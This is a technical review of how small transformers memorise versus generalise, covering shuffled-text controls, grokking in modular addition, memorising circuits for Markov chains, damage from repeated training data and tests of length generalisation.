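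Comparing a model's loss with that of an untrained or simpler predictor can also correct for how hard each text is. Some unseen texts are easy to predict, and raw loss can't distinguish them from memorised ones. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) tried to tell which texts large models had seen during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). When they compared one such text with one unseen text, picking the one with the lower loss was right about 62 per cent of the time for transformers. Comparing each loss with that of the same model before fine-tuning raised this to 76 per cent.

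The remaining control is to shuffle the text's tokens once, before training, and train the same architecture on the result. Shuffling keeps the token frequencies but removes the grammar and the story. No pattern in the order of the shuffled tokens carries over to new text, so no model can reliably beat always guessing the most frequent token on a held-out part. A model can still get the training part right by storing it. If it reaches 100 per cent accuracy there, then 100 per cent training accuracy on the real story is not evidence that the model has learned any structure.

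The model could probably memorise a shuffled story as well. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of a hundred 1s and 0s, showing some of them far more often than others. Even models with a single attention layer memorised many of the sequences, but accuracy fell to chance on new ones. They estimate a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the story model's 20,500 or so parameters could hold roughly 10,000 to 20,000 bits. The 910 shuffled answers would need at most about 9,300, so they would probably fit, though with less room to spare than the earlier estimates suggested.

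Fitting real text faster than shuffled text is evidence of structure only if both runs start from scratch with the same architecture and settings. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models memorised fresh sequences much faster than the original ones, and the largest one-layer model stored some of them after a single presentation. Neither set had any structure to discover, so the models had simply become better at memorising.

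### Overfitting without a held-out set

A baseline predictor can also show how a model's use of context changes during training. Timothy Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He compared their predictions with those of a large family of n-gram rules. Each rule looks at the last few tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", a rule might replace "tired" with a wildcard and average over everything that followed "the [any word] dog" in the training text.

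With up to seven tokens of context, the best-fitting rule had the same top prediction as the model for 78 per cent of held-out tokens, compared with 57 per cent for ordinary back-off. Nguyen chose the rule separately for each token, from 378 candidates, after seeing the model's prediction, so the higher figure does not show that the transformer is mostly an n-gram table. He calls the result a description and not an explanation, because it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit.

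His test for overfitting needs no held-out data. He trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters for ten epochs, long enough for validation loss to rise while training loss kept falling. Then he measured its loss when it could see only the last two to seven tokens. This short-context loss followed nearly the same curve on training and validation text, and eventually rose on both. He thinks the model was using its capacity to memorise full contexts and getting worse at predicting from shorter ones. He therefore proposes stopping training when the loss on short pieces of the training text begins to rise.

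This method may not work on overlapping windows. Nguyen cut his text into separate sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the model rarely had to predict anything from only a few tokens. With a stride of 1 and training at every position, almost every token in the story is also a target after one, two or three tokens of context. The model then trains directly on the short contexts that are supposed to reveal the problem, so the loss on them may never rise. One would have to check the method against an ordinary held-out curve before relying on it.

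Most later work studies the order in which models learn these statistics. Nguyen found that predictions first approach rules that use little context, then move away from them towards rules that use more. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends this kind of finding to other types of network, and *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) links plateaus in training to predictors that use only part of the relevant context. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) makes more practical use of n-grams. During fine-tuning, partial n-gram matches with a training passage rose before the model could recite it, while scores for passages it never memorised barely changed.

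### What a gap implies

A wide gap between training and held-out accuracy shows that the model's success on its training text depends on stored content, as long as the held-out text is not harder. If the held-out text is the last tenth of a story, for example, it may introduce new characters. A predictor built from training counts can't produce a word that never occurred in the training text, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of held-out words that did. Training several new models, each with a different block held out, shows whether the gap is due to one unusually hard passage.

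Even a wide gap between training and held-out accuracy on fair data doesn't rule out a general component. Suppose an induction head adds 2 to the logit of "kettle", while a stored passage adds 5 to the logit of "miller". The model predicts "miller", so accuracy doesn't reflect the head's effect. But the head still multiplies the odds of "kettle" against any unaffected token by $e^2$, or about seven, which might be visible in the loss.

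Du and colleagues saw something similar with corrupted sums. By step 4,000 of training, their model gave the true answer to nearly all of these sums, although it had seen only false answers to them. After about step 5,000, it began giving the false answers it had memorised, although it still partly computed the true ones. A wide gap between training and held-out accuracy can also close much later in training, which researchers call grokking.

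A narrow gap between training and held-out accuracy is weak evidence of general learning if both scores are low, since a model that has learned only the most frequent token has almost no gap. A model that scores 30 per cent on both training and held-out text may have learned nothing beyond bigrams if a bigram predictor also scores 30 per cent. If both scores are high and the split is clean, a narrow gap rules out pure storage, but the model may still be using a shortcut. Without a clean split, a model that stores everything can have a gap of zero.

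### Arithmetic with four sums left out

In text, it is hard to say which held-out tokens a general rule should get right, but arithmetic avoids this problem. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained character-level transformers of different sizes on every addition and subtraction of two single digits except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. That left 196 expressions for training. They tested each withheld expression ten times because the models sampled their answers.

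| Parameters | Addition | Subtraction | Withheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 |

The addition and subtraction scores cover all the expressions, including the withheld ones. An overall score of 98 per cent therefore includes a score of zero on the expressions the model had not seen. For the three larger models, the gap between training and held-out accuracy is 100 percentage points.

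Barron and White also trained the models on fifty statements of the form "Capital of X is Y". The smallest model got 8 per cent of them right and the others got all of them. They conclude that limited capacity pushes a model towards learning rules, while larger models memorise because they have the capacity to. When they trained the models on arithmetic and capitals together, none solved the withheld sums. The largest model also failed to solve them after 1.5 million training steps on arithmetic alone.

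This striking contrast rests on very little data. There are only four withheld expressions, and two of them have the same answer, so the forty attempts are far from forty independent tests. The results table gives one score per model, with no spread over random seeds. Barron and White report the best score each model reached during training on an evaluation that includes the withheld cases, so they selected each checkpoint partly on its held-out answers. Their validation set was the training set, so they couldn't use it to select checkpoints instead.

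The choice of sizes also favours the smallest model. Barron and White widened the network step by step until it learned the arithmetic, then doubled that width twice to get the next two models. The largest model also had more layers and a learning rate a thousand times lower. A control run with equal dropout and weight decay gave the same pattern, but kept the different learning rates.

The smallest model may have had enough room to memorise the answers. Each answer is one of 19 numbers and takes at most 4.2 bits, so all 196 need no more than about 830 bits. At 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, 1,460 parameters would hold between 730 and 1,460 bits. That rate is extrapolated from much larger models, but it leaves open whether the model learned a rule because it couldn't memorise the answers or because the rule was easier to find at that width.

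Whatever the model learned was also narrow. The withheld sums lie among familiar ones, such as 5+6 and 5+8, so a model could get them right by interpolating between them. When Barron and White let the numbers go up to 19 and left out the single-digit problems, the same model got none of the additions right and under 5 per cent of the subtractions.

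## Mechanisms that form during or after memorisation

A held-out gap is measured at one checkpoint, the weights saved at one moment in training. A model with a wide gap may have no general mechanism, may be partway through forming one while stored answers still dominate its output, or may have had one and lost it. Held-out accuracy can be equally poor in all three cases, so telling them apart takes measurements throughout training.

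### Modular addition

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a model has fitted its training data. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside a small transformer while its test accuracy seems stuck. The transformer's task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

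Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. Their main model had one layer, four attention heads, a width of 128 and 512 MLP neurons. They updated the weights once per epoch, using the whole training set and strong weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

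By the end, the model was adding numbers as rotations around a circle:

1. The embedding turns the number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using the standard rules for the cosine and sine of a sum, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
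3. The output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ a logit that contains $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, with a cosine of 1, from the closest wrong answer, with 0.998. The model used five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the results. A wrong answer that nearly matches at one frequency is usually far off at another. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only about 2.6.

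Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the final model's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of it was already there. For each checkpoint, the procedure is as follows:

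1. Run the model on all 12,769 pairs. For each candidate answer, the logits form a grid with 113 rows for $a$ and 113 columns for $b$.
2. Apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites each grid as a sum of waves.
3. For restricted loss, keep only the constant term and the waves that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. Convert these back into logits and compute the loss. A low value means that the circular addition gives the right answers on its own.
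4. For excluded loss, remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. Compute the loss on the training pairs. A low value means that the model can fit its training data without the circular addition.

Excluded loss relies on Nanda and colleagues' assumption that the model spreads memorised answers over many frequencies, so that removing a few would hardly affect them.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
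|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Excluded loss rises between epochs 1,400 and 9,000, which means that the model depends more and more on the circular addition, even for pairs it had already memorised. A checkpoint from epoch 9,000 would still look like a pure memoriser, because it gets the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong, and its test loss has hardly moved for thousands of epochs. The stored answers presumably still add large logits to wrong numbers on new pairs, and these outweigh the circuit's output. Test accuracy rises only during cleanup, when the model loses the stored answers.

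Weight decay seems to drive both changes. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation, then drops sharply during cleanup. Once the circuit gives the right answers, the memorised answers no longer reduce the loss much, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that store them. On this task, the models grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation, and they took much longer with less weight decay.

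Nanda and colleagues also found that, with enough training pairs, training and test loss fell sharply together. The long delay therefore resulted from training on relatively few pairs and was not a necessary stage in learning the algorithm.

### Whether these measures give advance warning

Computing either loss requires knowing which frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues got these from the finished model. Someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 would have 56 candidate frequencies and no basis yet for choosing the right five. With a less familiar task, they wouldn't even know to look for Fourier frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

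Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested the idea on a task where the relevant frequencies are known beforehand. Their network classifies whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). The correct outputs form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, so Lin and Wang could define restricted loss in advance by keeping only the checkerboard part of the output and a constant.

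In the four runs Lin and Wang examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau, which lasted thousands of epochs. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. They also found almost no trace of the checkerboard in the activations of the last hidden layer until test loss began to fall.

This test covers only one task and uses an MLP instead of a transformer, but it suggests that a generalising circuit is not always forming during a long plateau in test accuracy. In modular addition, the generalising mechanism forms over thousands of epochs while test accuracy is poor. In the parity task, the rule was nearly undetectable by these measures until just before accuracy improved.

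The size of the weights is an alternative that can be measured without knowing the algorithm, but it also fails on the parity task. In the runs Lin and Wang analysed, the average weight norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value throughout the plateau. In their example run, the norm began a lasting decline only around the time test loss improved.

Lin and Wang found an earlier sign. Starting from saved checkpoints, they raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the model generalised. Later in the plateau, larger increases reliably led to earlier generalisation, and larger decreases to later generalisation. This ordering appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the unmodified run reached 90 per cent test accuracy.

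The method isn't practical as a forecast, though. To see whether a checkpoint responds this way, one has to train the modified copies until they generalise, and by then one could have trained the original run to the same point. It also takes a lot of compute. Lin and Wang trained 3,310 modified copies for one example run.

### Four reference predictors for Markov chains

Excluded loss treats memorisation as whatever remains after removing the known circuit. In their Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues identified both how the model memorises and how it generalises.

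Each of their chains has ten states and a 10 × 10 table of probabilities for moving from one state to another. They drew $K$ tables at random before training and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they chose one of the $K$ chains and generated up to 256 states from it. The sequences were new every time, so a model could memorise only the tables. The held-out test used sequences generated from tables outside the training set.

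Suppose the current state is $\mu$ and the model has to give a probability to each possible next state $\tau$. Gibson and colleagues' four ideal predictors calculate it as follows:

| Predictor | Evidence from the sequence | Probability of $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | how often each state has occurred | $(n_\tau + 1)/(n + 10)$ |
| 2-Gen | how often each state has followed $\mu$ | $(m_{\tau\mu} + 1)/(n_\mu + 10)$ |
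| 1-Mem | state frequencies, used to identify the training chain | stored probability of $\mu \to \tau$, averaged over the likely chains |
| 2-Mem | pairs of neighbouring states, used to identify the training chain | stored probability of $\mu \to \tau$, averaged over the likely chains |

Here $n$ is the number of states so far, $n_\tau$ is how often $\tau$ has occurred, $n_\mu$ is how often some state has followed $\mu$, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ is how often that state was $\tau$.

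For example, if 8 of the sequence's 20 transitions out of state A lead to B, 2-Gen gives B a probability of $(8+1)/(20+10)$, or 30 per cent. If the pairs in the sequence fit only one training chain, and that chain moves from A to B 37 per cent of the time, 2-Mem gives 37 per cent. 2-Mem has an advantage on a training chain because it needs only enough context to identify the chain. In one comparison with 128 chains, it came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to become comparable. On a new chain, however, 2-Mem can only mix the training chains' tables, which are wrong for that chain.

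To find the closest match, Gibson and colleagues calculated

$$D(\hat\pi, \hat\pi_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_\theta)\right\rangle_{\text{training chains}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\langle D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_\theta)\right\rangle_{\text{new chains}}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is a reference predictor and $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The angle brackets are averages over sequences, and the divergence is also averaged over positions in each sequence.

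The training chains alone would not distinguish the predictors well, because both 2-Gen and 2-Mem approach the true probabilities on long sequences from a training chain. New chains distinguish these two, because only 2-Gen still works on them.

### How the model memorises

Gibson and colleagues used attention patterns to check these matches. They measured how much the first layer attends to the previous state, how much the second layer attends to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current one, and how many positions each layer spreads its attention over.

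| Closest predictor | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen or 1-Mem | spread over the sequence | not a distinguishing feature |
| 2-Gen | previous state | states that followed the current one before |
| 2-Mem | previous state | spread over the sequence |

The 2-Gen pattern is a statistical version of the induction head. It averages over all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, whereas an induction head copies the state that followed one earlier match. Every induction head needs something like a previous-state head, but previous-state heads appear in both 2-Gen and 2-Mem, so finding one in a small model is not evidence of an induction head.

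Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating connections between components one at a time. They replaced the vector that one component passes to another with its average over a batch of sequences, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They kept the connections with large effects, removed all the others together to see whether the remaining circuit still worked, and made a few adjustments.

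The circuit for 2-Mem has four steps:

1. The first attention layer brings each state together with the one before it.
2. The first MLP turns every such pair into a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, identifies the training chain.
4. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the next one.

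The first MLP has to be nonlinear. If each pair's vector were a sum of one part for each state, averaging would leave only the frequencies of single states and lose which state followed which.

Activation patching supports this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the model processed a chain A sequence, the model predicted with chain B's probabilities. Researchers can therefore trace the computation behind memorising, as they can trace an induction head, and alter it.

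Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit in a model trained on 32 chains, and it is less complete for models trained on more. With 64 or 128 chains, the same connections performed poorly on their own, and adding more one at a time helped only a little. Patching the task vector still had the expected effect in those models, so the general description probably applies to them, but the list of connections does not.

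A circuit with this design can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model with only the pair encoder, the averaging step and the decoder. When they trained it on enough chains and gave the task vector about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a 10 × 10 table, it worked on new chains nearly as well as 2-Gen. When they trained it on few chains, it memorised them even with a task vector that large. Even when a model's circuit is known, one therefore still has to test the model on chains it has not seen to tell whether it generalises.

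### A general solution that later disappears

All of the transformers started out close to 1-Gen. What came next depended on the number of training chains:

- **Fewer than about 94 chains.** The model moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. It never developed an induction head.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000 chains.** The model abruptly switched to 2-Gen and worked on new chains. With further training, it went over to 2-Mem and stopped generalising.
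- **More than about 7,000 chains.** The model should stay with 2-Gen indefinitely.

Gibson and colleagues call the lower threshold $K_1^*$ and the upper one $K_2^*$. They found direct evidence for $K_1^*$ by training 64 models with different random seeds on 94 chains. Some models formed an induction head fairly early, others had not formed one after 50,000 updates, and few fell in between.

The threshold $K_2^*$ is extrapolated. The time from 2-Gen's appearance to its replacement grew roughly as $1/(K_2^*-K)^2$, and fitting this curve gave a threshold of about 7,000. By that formula, 2-Gen should last four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. A second estimate, based on the falling share of chains the models memorised, was nearer 5,000.

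In the middle range, the model generalises first and memorises later, which is the reverse of grokking. It switches to memorising because 2-Mem gives a lower loss on the training chains. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint would find a wide held-out gap and no induction head, and might conclude that the model had never learned a general solution, even though an earlier checkpoint would show one.

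### Learning speed and capacity

Limited capacity can't explain the lower threshold. A transformer trained on somewhat more than 94 chains generalises first, but it eventually memorises the chains too, so it has room to store them. Barron and White did use capacity to explain their arithmetic results, which they interpreted as a model generalising once there is too much training data to store.

Gibson and colleagues argue that the lower threshold depends on which mechanism develops faster. Adding chains slows memorisation, but an induction head takes about the same time to form. Above 94 chains, the induction head forms first.

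A simple formula shows why a small lead can decide the outcome. Suppose the model mixes the predictions of two subcircuits:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

If subcircuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than $b$ does, training increases $\vartheta$. The gradient that improves $a$ is multiplied by $\vartheta$, and the gradient that improves $b$ by $1-\vartheta$. So whichever subcircuit currently predicts better gets more influence over the output and also learns faster, even if the other would eventually have been better.

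Two experiments support this account. In one, Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state. The architecture was unchanged, but the model needed about twice as many chains to generalise. In the other, they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, which raised the number of chains needed about tenfold.

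They also explain why the induction head appears suddenly. Its two parts, one in each attention layer, are of little use without each other, so the loss in a simplified transformer is almost flat at first. Small statistical regularities in the sequences slowly strengthen both parts until they work together and the loss drops. In both theory and simulations of this simplified model, the delay before the drop grows roughly as $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the sequence length. Gibson and colleagues caution that other optimisers and ways of encoding position can change that relationship.

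Capacity still seems to matter for the upper threshold. In the simplified memorising model, the number of chains it could usefully store rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a point. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that decodes the task vector cut that number tenfold, while deepening the pair encoder made almost no difference. The limit seems to come from retrieving the stored probabilities rather than from recognising which chain produced the sequence.

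### Repeated text and the loss of copying

Markov chains are very different from text, but an older experiment suggests that memorisation can also damage copying in language models. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text appeared only once, but a small part was repeated many times.

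They expressed the damage as a reduction in effective model size. If a model performs only as well as one a third of its size trained without the repeated text, the reduction is threefold. They measured copying by the loss on a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated eleven times, and induction heads by a prefix-matching score, which measures how closely a head's attention follows the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

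When 3 per cent of the training tokens came from repeated text, at the most harmful number of repetitions, the reductions were:

| Measure | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary test text | at most 1.15-fold |
| Prefix-matching score | 1.47-fold on average |
| Copying | up to threefold |

Hernandez and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the reduction in prefix-matching score. In their summary of results they give an average of 32 per cent, which agrees with the 1.47-fold figure in the table, but elsewhere they describe the reduction as twofold.

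The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. The model doesn't memorise a large amount of text that appears only a few times, and it needs little capacity to memorise a tiny amount that appears very often. Between these extremes, it can memorise the text, but doing so takes a lot of capacity.

Hernandez and colleagues use approximate losses to illustrate why training might favour memorisation even when it makes a model noticeably worse on new text. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half that size has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the 10 per cent of its training tokens that are repeated, and as a result does no better than the smaller one on the rest. Its average training loss is then $0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$, slightly below 2.0.

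The effect is visible in individual predictions. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, a one-layer model trained without the repeated text gave "ters" a probability of over 97 per cent after "Pot" in the last three occurrences of "Potters". A one-layer model trained with 10 per cent repeated text gave it less than 4 per cent, although the name had already appeared in the paragraph. A one-layer model makes this prediction with skip-trigrams, because an induction head needs two layers.

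At the worst point, some two-layer models trained on 50 per cent repeated text predicted the paragraph no better no matter how many copies they had already seen. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a skip-trigram head had replaced the induction head in the model they examined. But when they traced how much each attention head contributed to the predictions, they couldn't tell whether the induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it.

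These results show that copying and induction-head scores fall together when memorisation does the most damage, but not that the two mechanisms compete for the same weights. Hernandez and colleagues also did not test weight decay, dropout or early stopping, any of which might reduce the damage. Their models trained on plenty of text only once, whereas the short-story model trained on all its text 150 times.

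### What to try on a model that has memorised its windows

If the researcher saved earlier checkpoints, the easiest step for a model like the one trained on the short story is to measure its induction scores on repeated random tokens at each checkpoint. A score that rises and then falls would suggest that an induction head formed and later disappeared. If the score rises and stays high while ordinary held-out accuracy is poor, the head may still be there but have too little influence on the output.

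Continuing to train with more weight decay is worth trying if the answers follow an exact rule, as in modular addition. Training a second copy from the same checkpoint without the change shows whether any improvement comes from the extra weight decay or just from the extra training. It also makes sense to count weight updates instead of epochs. The story model had only about 4,350 updates, while the main modular-addition model needed around 10,000 before it generalised.

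Training on more varied data will often be more informative than training longer on the same data. Gibson and colleagues' results suggest increasing the number of different sources while keeping the architecture and the number of updates fixed. For text, that would mean using many stories instead of one, though there is no reason to expect the threshold of 94 chains to carry over. If an induction head then appears, the architecture and settings can produce one, and training on a single story had probably prevented it.

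That would not reveal whether the original model already contained a latent mechanism. To test this, one could train that model on new data and compare it with a fresh model trained in the same way. A faster start might point to a useful mechanism, but it might also reflect the earlier finding that already trained models memorise faster. Previous training can also make a model do worse. Hernandez and colleagues took models trained on 90 per cent repeated text and continued training them on Python code. These models soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse than models trained on the code from scratch.

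Training for longer is pointless if nothing in the training data determines the held-out answers. This is true of a shuffled story and nearly true of much of an ordinary one. Longer training is also unlikely to help if the model has already fitted its training data and has no regularisation, because the loss then changes the weights very little. In Gibson and colleagues' intermediate range, further training removes the general solution.

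Even on a task with an exact rule, one failed run is weak evidence that a model can't learn the rule. Lin and Wang ran their parity task 1,000 times with the same data and settings, and only 177 runs had a test accuracy of at least 95 per cent after 10,000 epochs. At that success rate, five runs would all fail about 38 per cent of the time, and it would take 16 runs for the chance of them all failing to fall below 5 per cent.

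## Tests on longer and altered inputs

A model can use a shortcut to get held-out inputs right, so researchers also look for inputs on which the shortcut and a general mechanism would give different answers. Most often they make the inputs longer. Rearranging inputs without changing their length is often more informative, because it changes fewer things at once.

### How to run a length test

A good example is a counting task from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* Given "2 5 >", the model has to write "2 3 4 5" and stop. A length test on such a task goes as follows:

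1. Fix a rule that gives one correct answer at every length. Counting does this, but continuing a story does not.
2. Train on inputs of many lengths up to a maximum $n$. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on sequences of a single length, the model did not extend to longer ones at all.
3. Check that the model does well on new inputs of length $n$. If it is already near the floor, as the story model was, a longer test has nothing to measure.
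4. Measure accuracy at each greater length separately.
5. Recompute the baseline at each length. Guessing among the values in a key-value prompt, for instance, is right less often with each extra pair.

Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of 100 numbers. The training counts could start and end anywhere between 0 and 155, so training had already covered the facts needed for the longer test, such as which number follows 119. If the training counts had never gone past the number 50, a model might have failed the longer test only because it had never seen "51".

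Researchers also have to choose the model without using its results on the final test. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on lengths up to 50, chose their settings by performance on lengths up to 100, and drew their conclusions from lengths 101 to 150.

Scoring whole sequences can make a model look worse on longer ones even when its accuracy per token stays the same. If a model gets each token right 99 per cent of the time, independently, it gets 61 per cent of 50-token answers completely right but only 22 per cent of 150-token answers. Reporting accuracy per token avoids this, as long as the model receives the correct earlier tokens at each step, because otherwise one early mistake can cause errors in all the tokens after it.

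### Why a sound mechanism can fail

Many small models learn a separate vector for each position. If the training windows are 24 tokens long, the vectors for positions 25 to 40 stay close to their random starting values, and the model adds them to the tokens at those positions. An induction head could then fail even though its matching and copying steps work.

To control for untrained position vectors, researchers can train all of them without using longer problems. Huang and colleagues place each short example at a random offset within a longer context. Zhou and colleagues fill the context with several examples and shift them along it. With random offsets, a 50-token example never uses positions 1 and 150 together, so attention between such distant positions remains untrained. The model may then attend there by accident.

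Rotary encoding, the usual method in large language models, has a related problem. It rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. If one pair of coordinates turns by 0.1 radians per token, training on 24-token windows covers angles up to 2.3 radians. A 40-token input produces angles up to 3.9 radians, and the model has had no training on those above 2.3.

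In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separate new distances from new positions by keeping the context at 256 tokens. Their sequences consist of random numbers with occasional markers. When the model reaches the second marker of a pair, it has to copy the ten tokens before the first. In training, the markers in a pair were 15 to 25 tokens apart. The test used other distances between markers, but every position in the context, and every distance between two positions, had already occurred in training.

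The eight-layer models were accurate within the trained range and less accurate outside it. Models with rotary encoding did worst, and models with no position encoding did best. The latter can still infer order because each position attends only to earlier ones. No angle was new in these tests, so unfamiliar angles can't explain why the rotary models failed. A rotary model that fails a length test may therefore have learned to copy only over certain distances.

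Attention can also become too weak. Suppose the correct token's attention score is higher than every other token's by $g$. With $n$ tokens in the context, its attention weight is

$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

For $g = 4$, the weight on the right token is 0.70 with 24 tokens, 0.58 with 40 and 0.19 with 240. At 240 tokens, the head still gives the right token the most weight, but most of what it copies comes from other tokens. In their theoretical model, Huang and colleagues prevent this by multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the input length.

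The same correction works as a control on a trained model. Multiplying the scores by $\ln n / \ln 24$ at test time leaves them unchanged at 24 tokens, and in the example it raises the weight at 240 tokens from 0.19 to 0.81. If accuracy recovers, the model was still finding the right token.

A more general control lengthens the input without enlarging the problem. For the key-value task, one could include filler tokens in some shorter training prompts, then test the model on a three-pair prompt padded with filler to the length of a four-pair prompt. If the model fails on the padded prompt, it has trouble with length itself. If it handles the padding but fails with four pairs, the extra pair causes the failure.

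### Why a shortcut can pass

A model that uses only the last 24 tokens will score the same with 40 tokens of context as with 24, and on ordinary text those 24 are often enough to predict well. A test of longer context should therefore make the answer depend on the 16 added tokens. For example, a test for induction can place the only earlier occurrence of the current token in the first 16 positions. If the model uses the added context, changing the token after that occurrence should change the prediction.

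A test on longer inputs is also unreliable if the evidence is always near the end. For example, if the last pair in a key-value prompt is always the right one, a model that copies from the last pair would pass with any number of pairs. Putting the right pair in each position equally often exposes this.

A model can sometimes track a machine's state at any input length by looking only at the current letter. Suppose the machine alternates between two states as it reads "abababab", and the model has to name the state after each letter. Each letter always goes with the same state, so the model can ignore the earlier ones. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) put a separator after every letter and ask for the state only at the separators. They also remove the position encoding. The model then has to use attention to retrieve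 even the latest letter, without a position vector to show which letter that is.

Longer inputs may also be no harder than short ones. When two numbers are added, a carry from the right can pass through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Even 50-digit sums therefore rarely contain long chains of carries, and a model that uses only a few columns to the right of each digit will get most digits correct.

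Zhou and colleagues tested this with sums that had the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619. They had added markers to the digits so that the model could match up columns. With these markers, models generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer from left to right or from right to left. Random sums alone would not have shown that the direction mattered. On the sums with the longest chains, the left-to-right models did not generalise to greater lengths at all, while most right-to-left models were perfect on 50-digit sums after training on more than 40 digits.

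### Which rules a transformer can extend

A transformer may also fail because its architecture has no simple way to carry out the rule at every length. Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L, a small programming language, to describe what is simple for a transformer. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and programs can't contain loops. They can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

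Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a fully trained transformer will probably work on longer inputs than it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count | yes | trained to 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
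| Copy, no repeated tokens | yes | trained to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Find the most frequent token | yes | trained to 10, median accuracy 50% at 60 |
| Sort | yes | trained to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy, only two different tokens | no | fails |
| Addition, parity | no | chance level at 5 or more extra tokens |

In the copying task where no token repeats, an induction head can copy a string of any length, because each token has only one earlier match. In the task with only two different tokens, each token has many earlier matches, so the model has to keep track of its exact place in the string.

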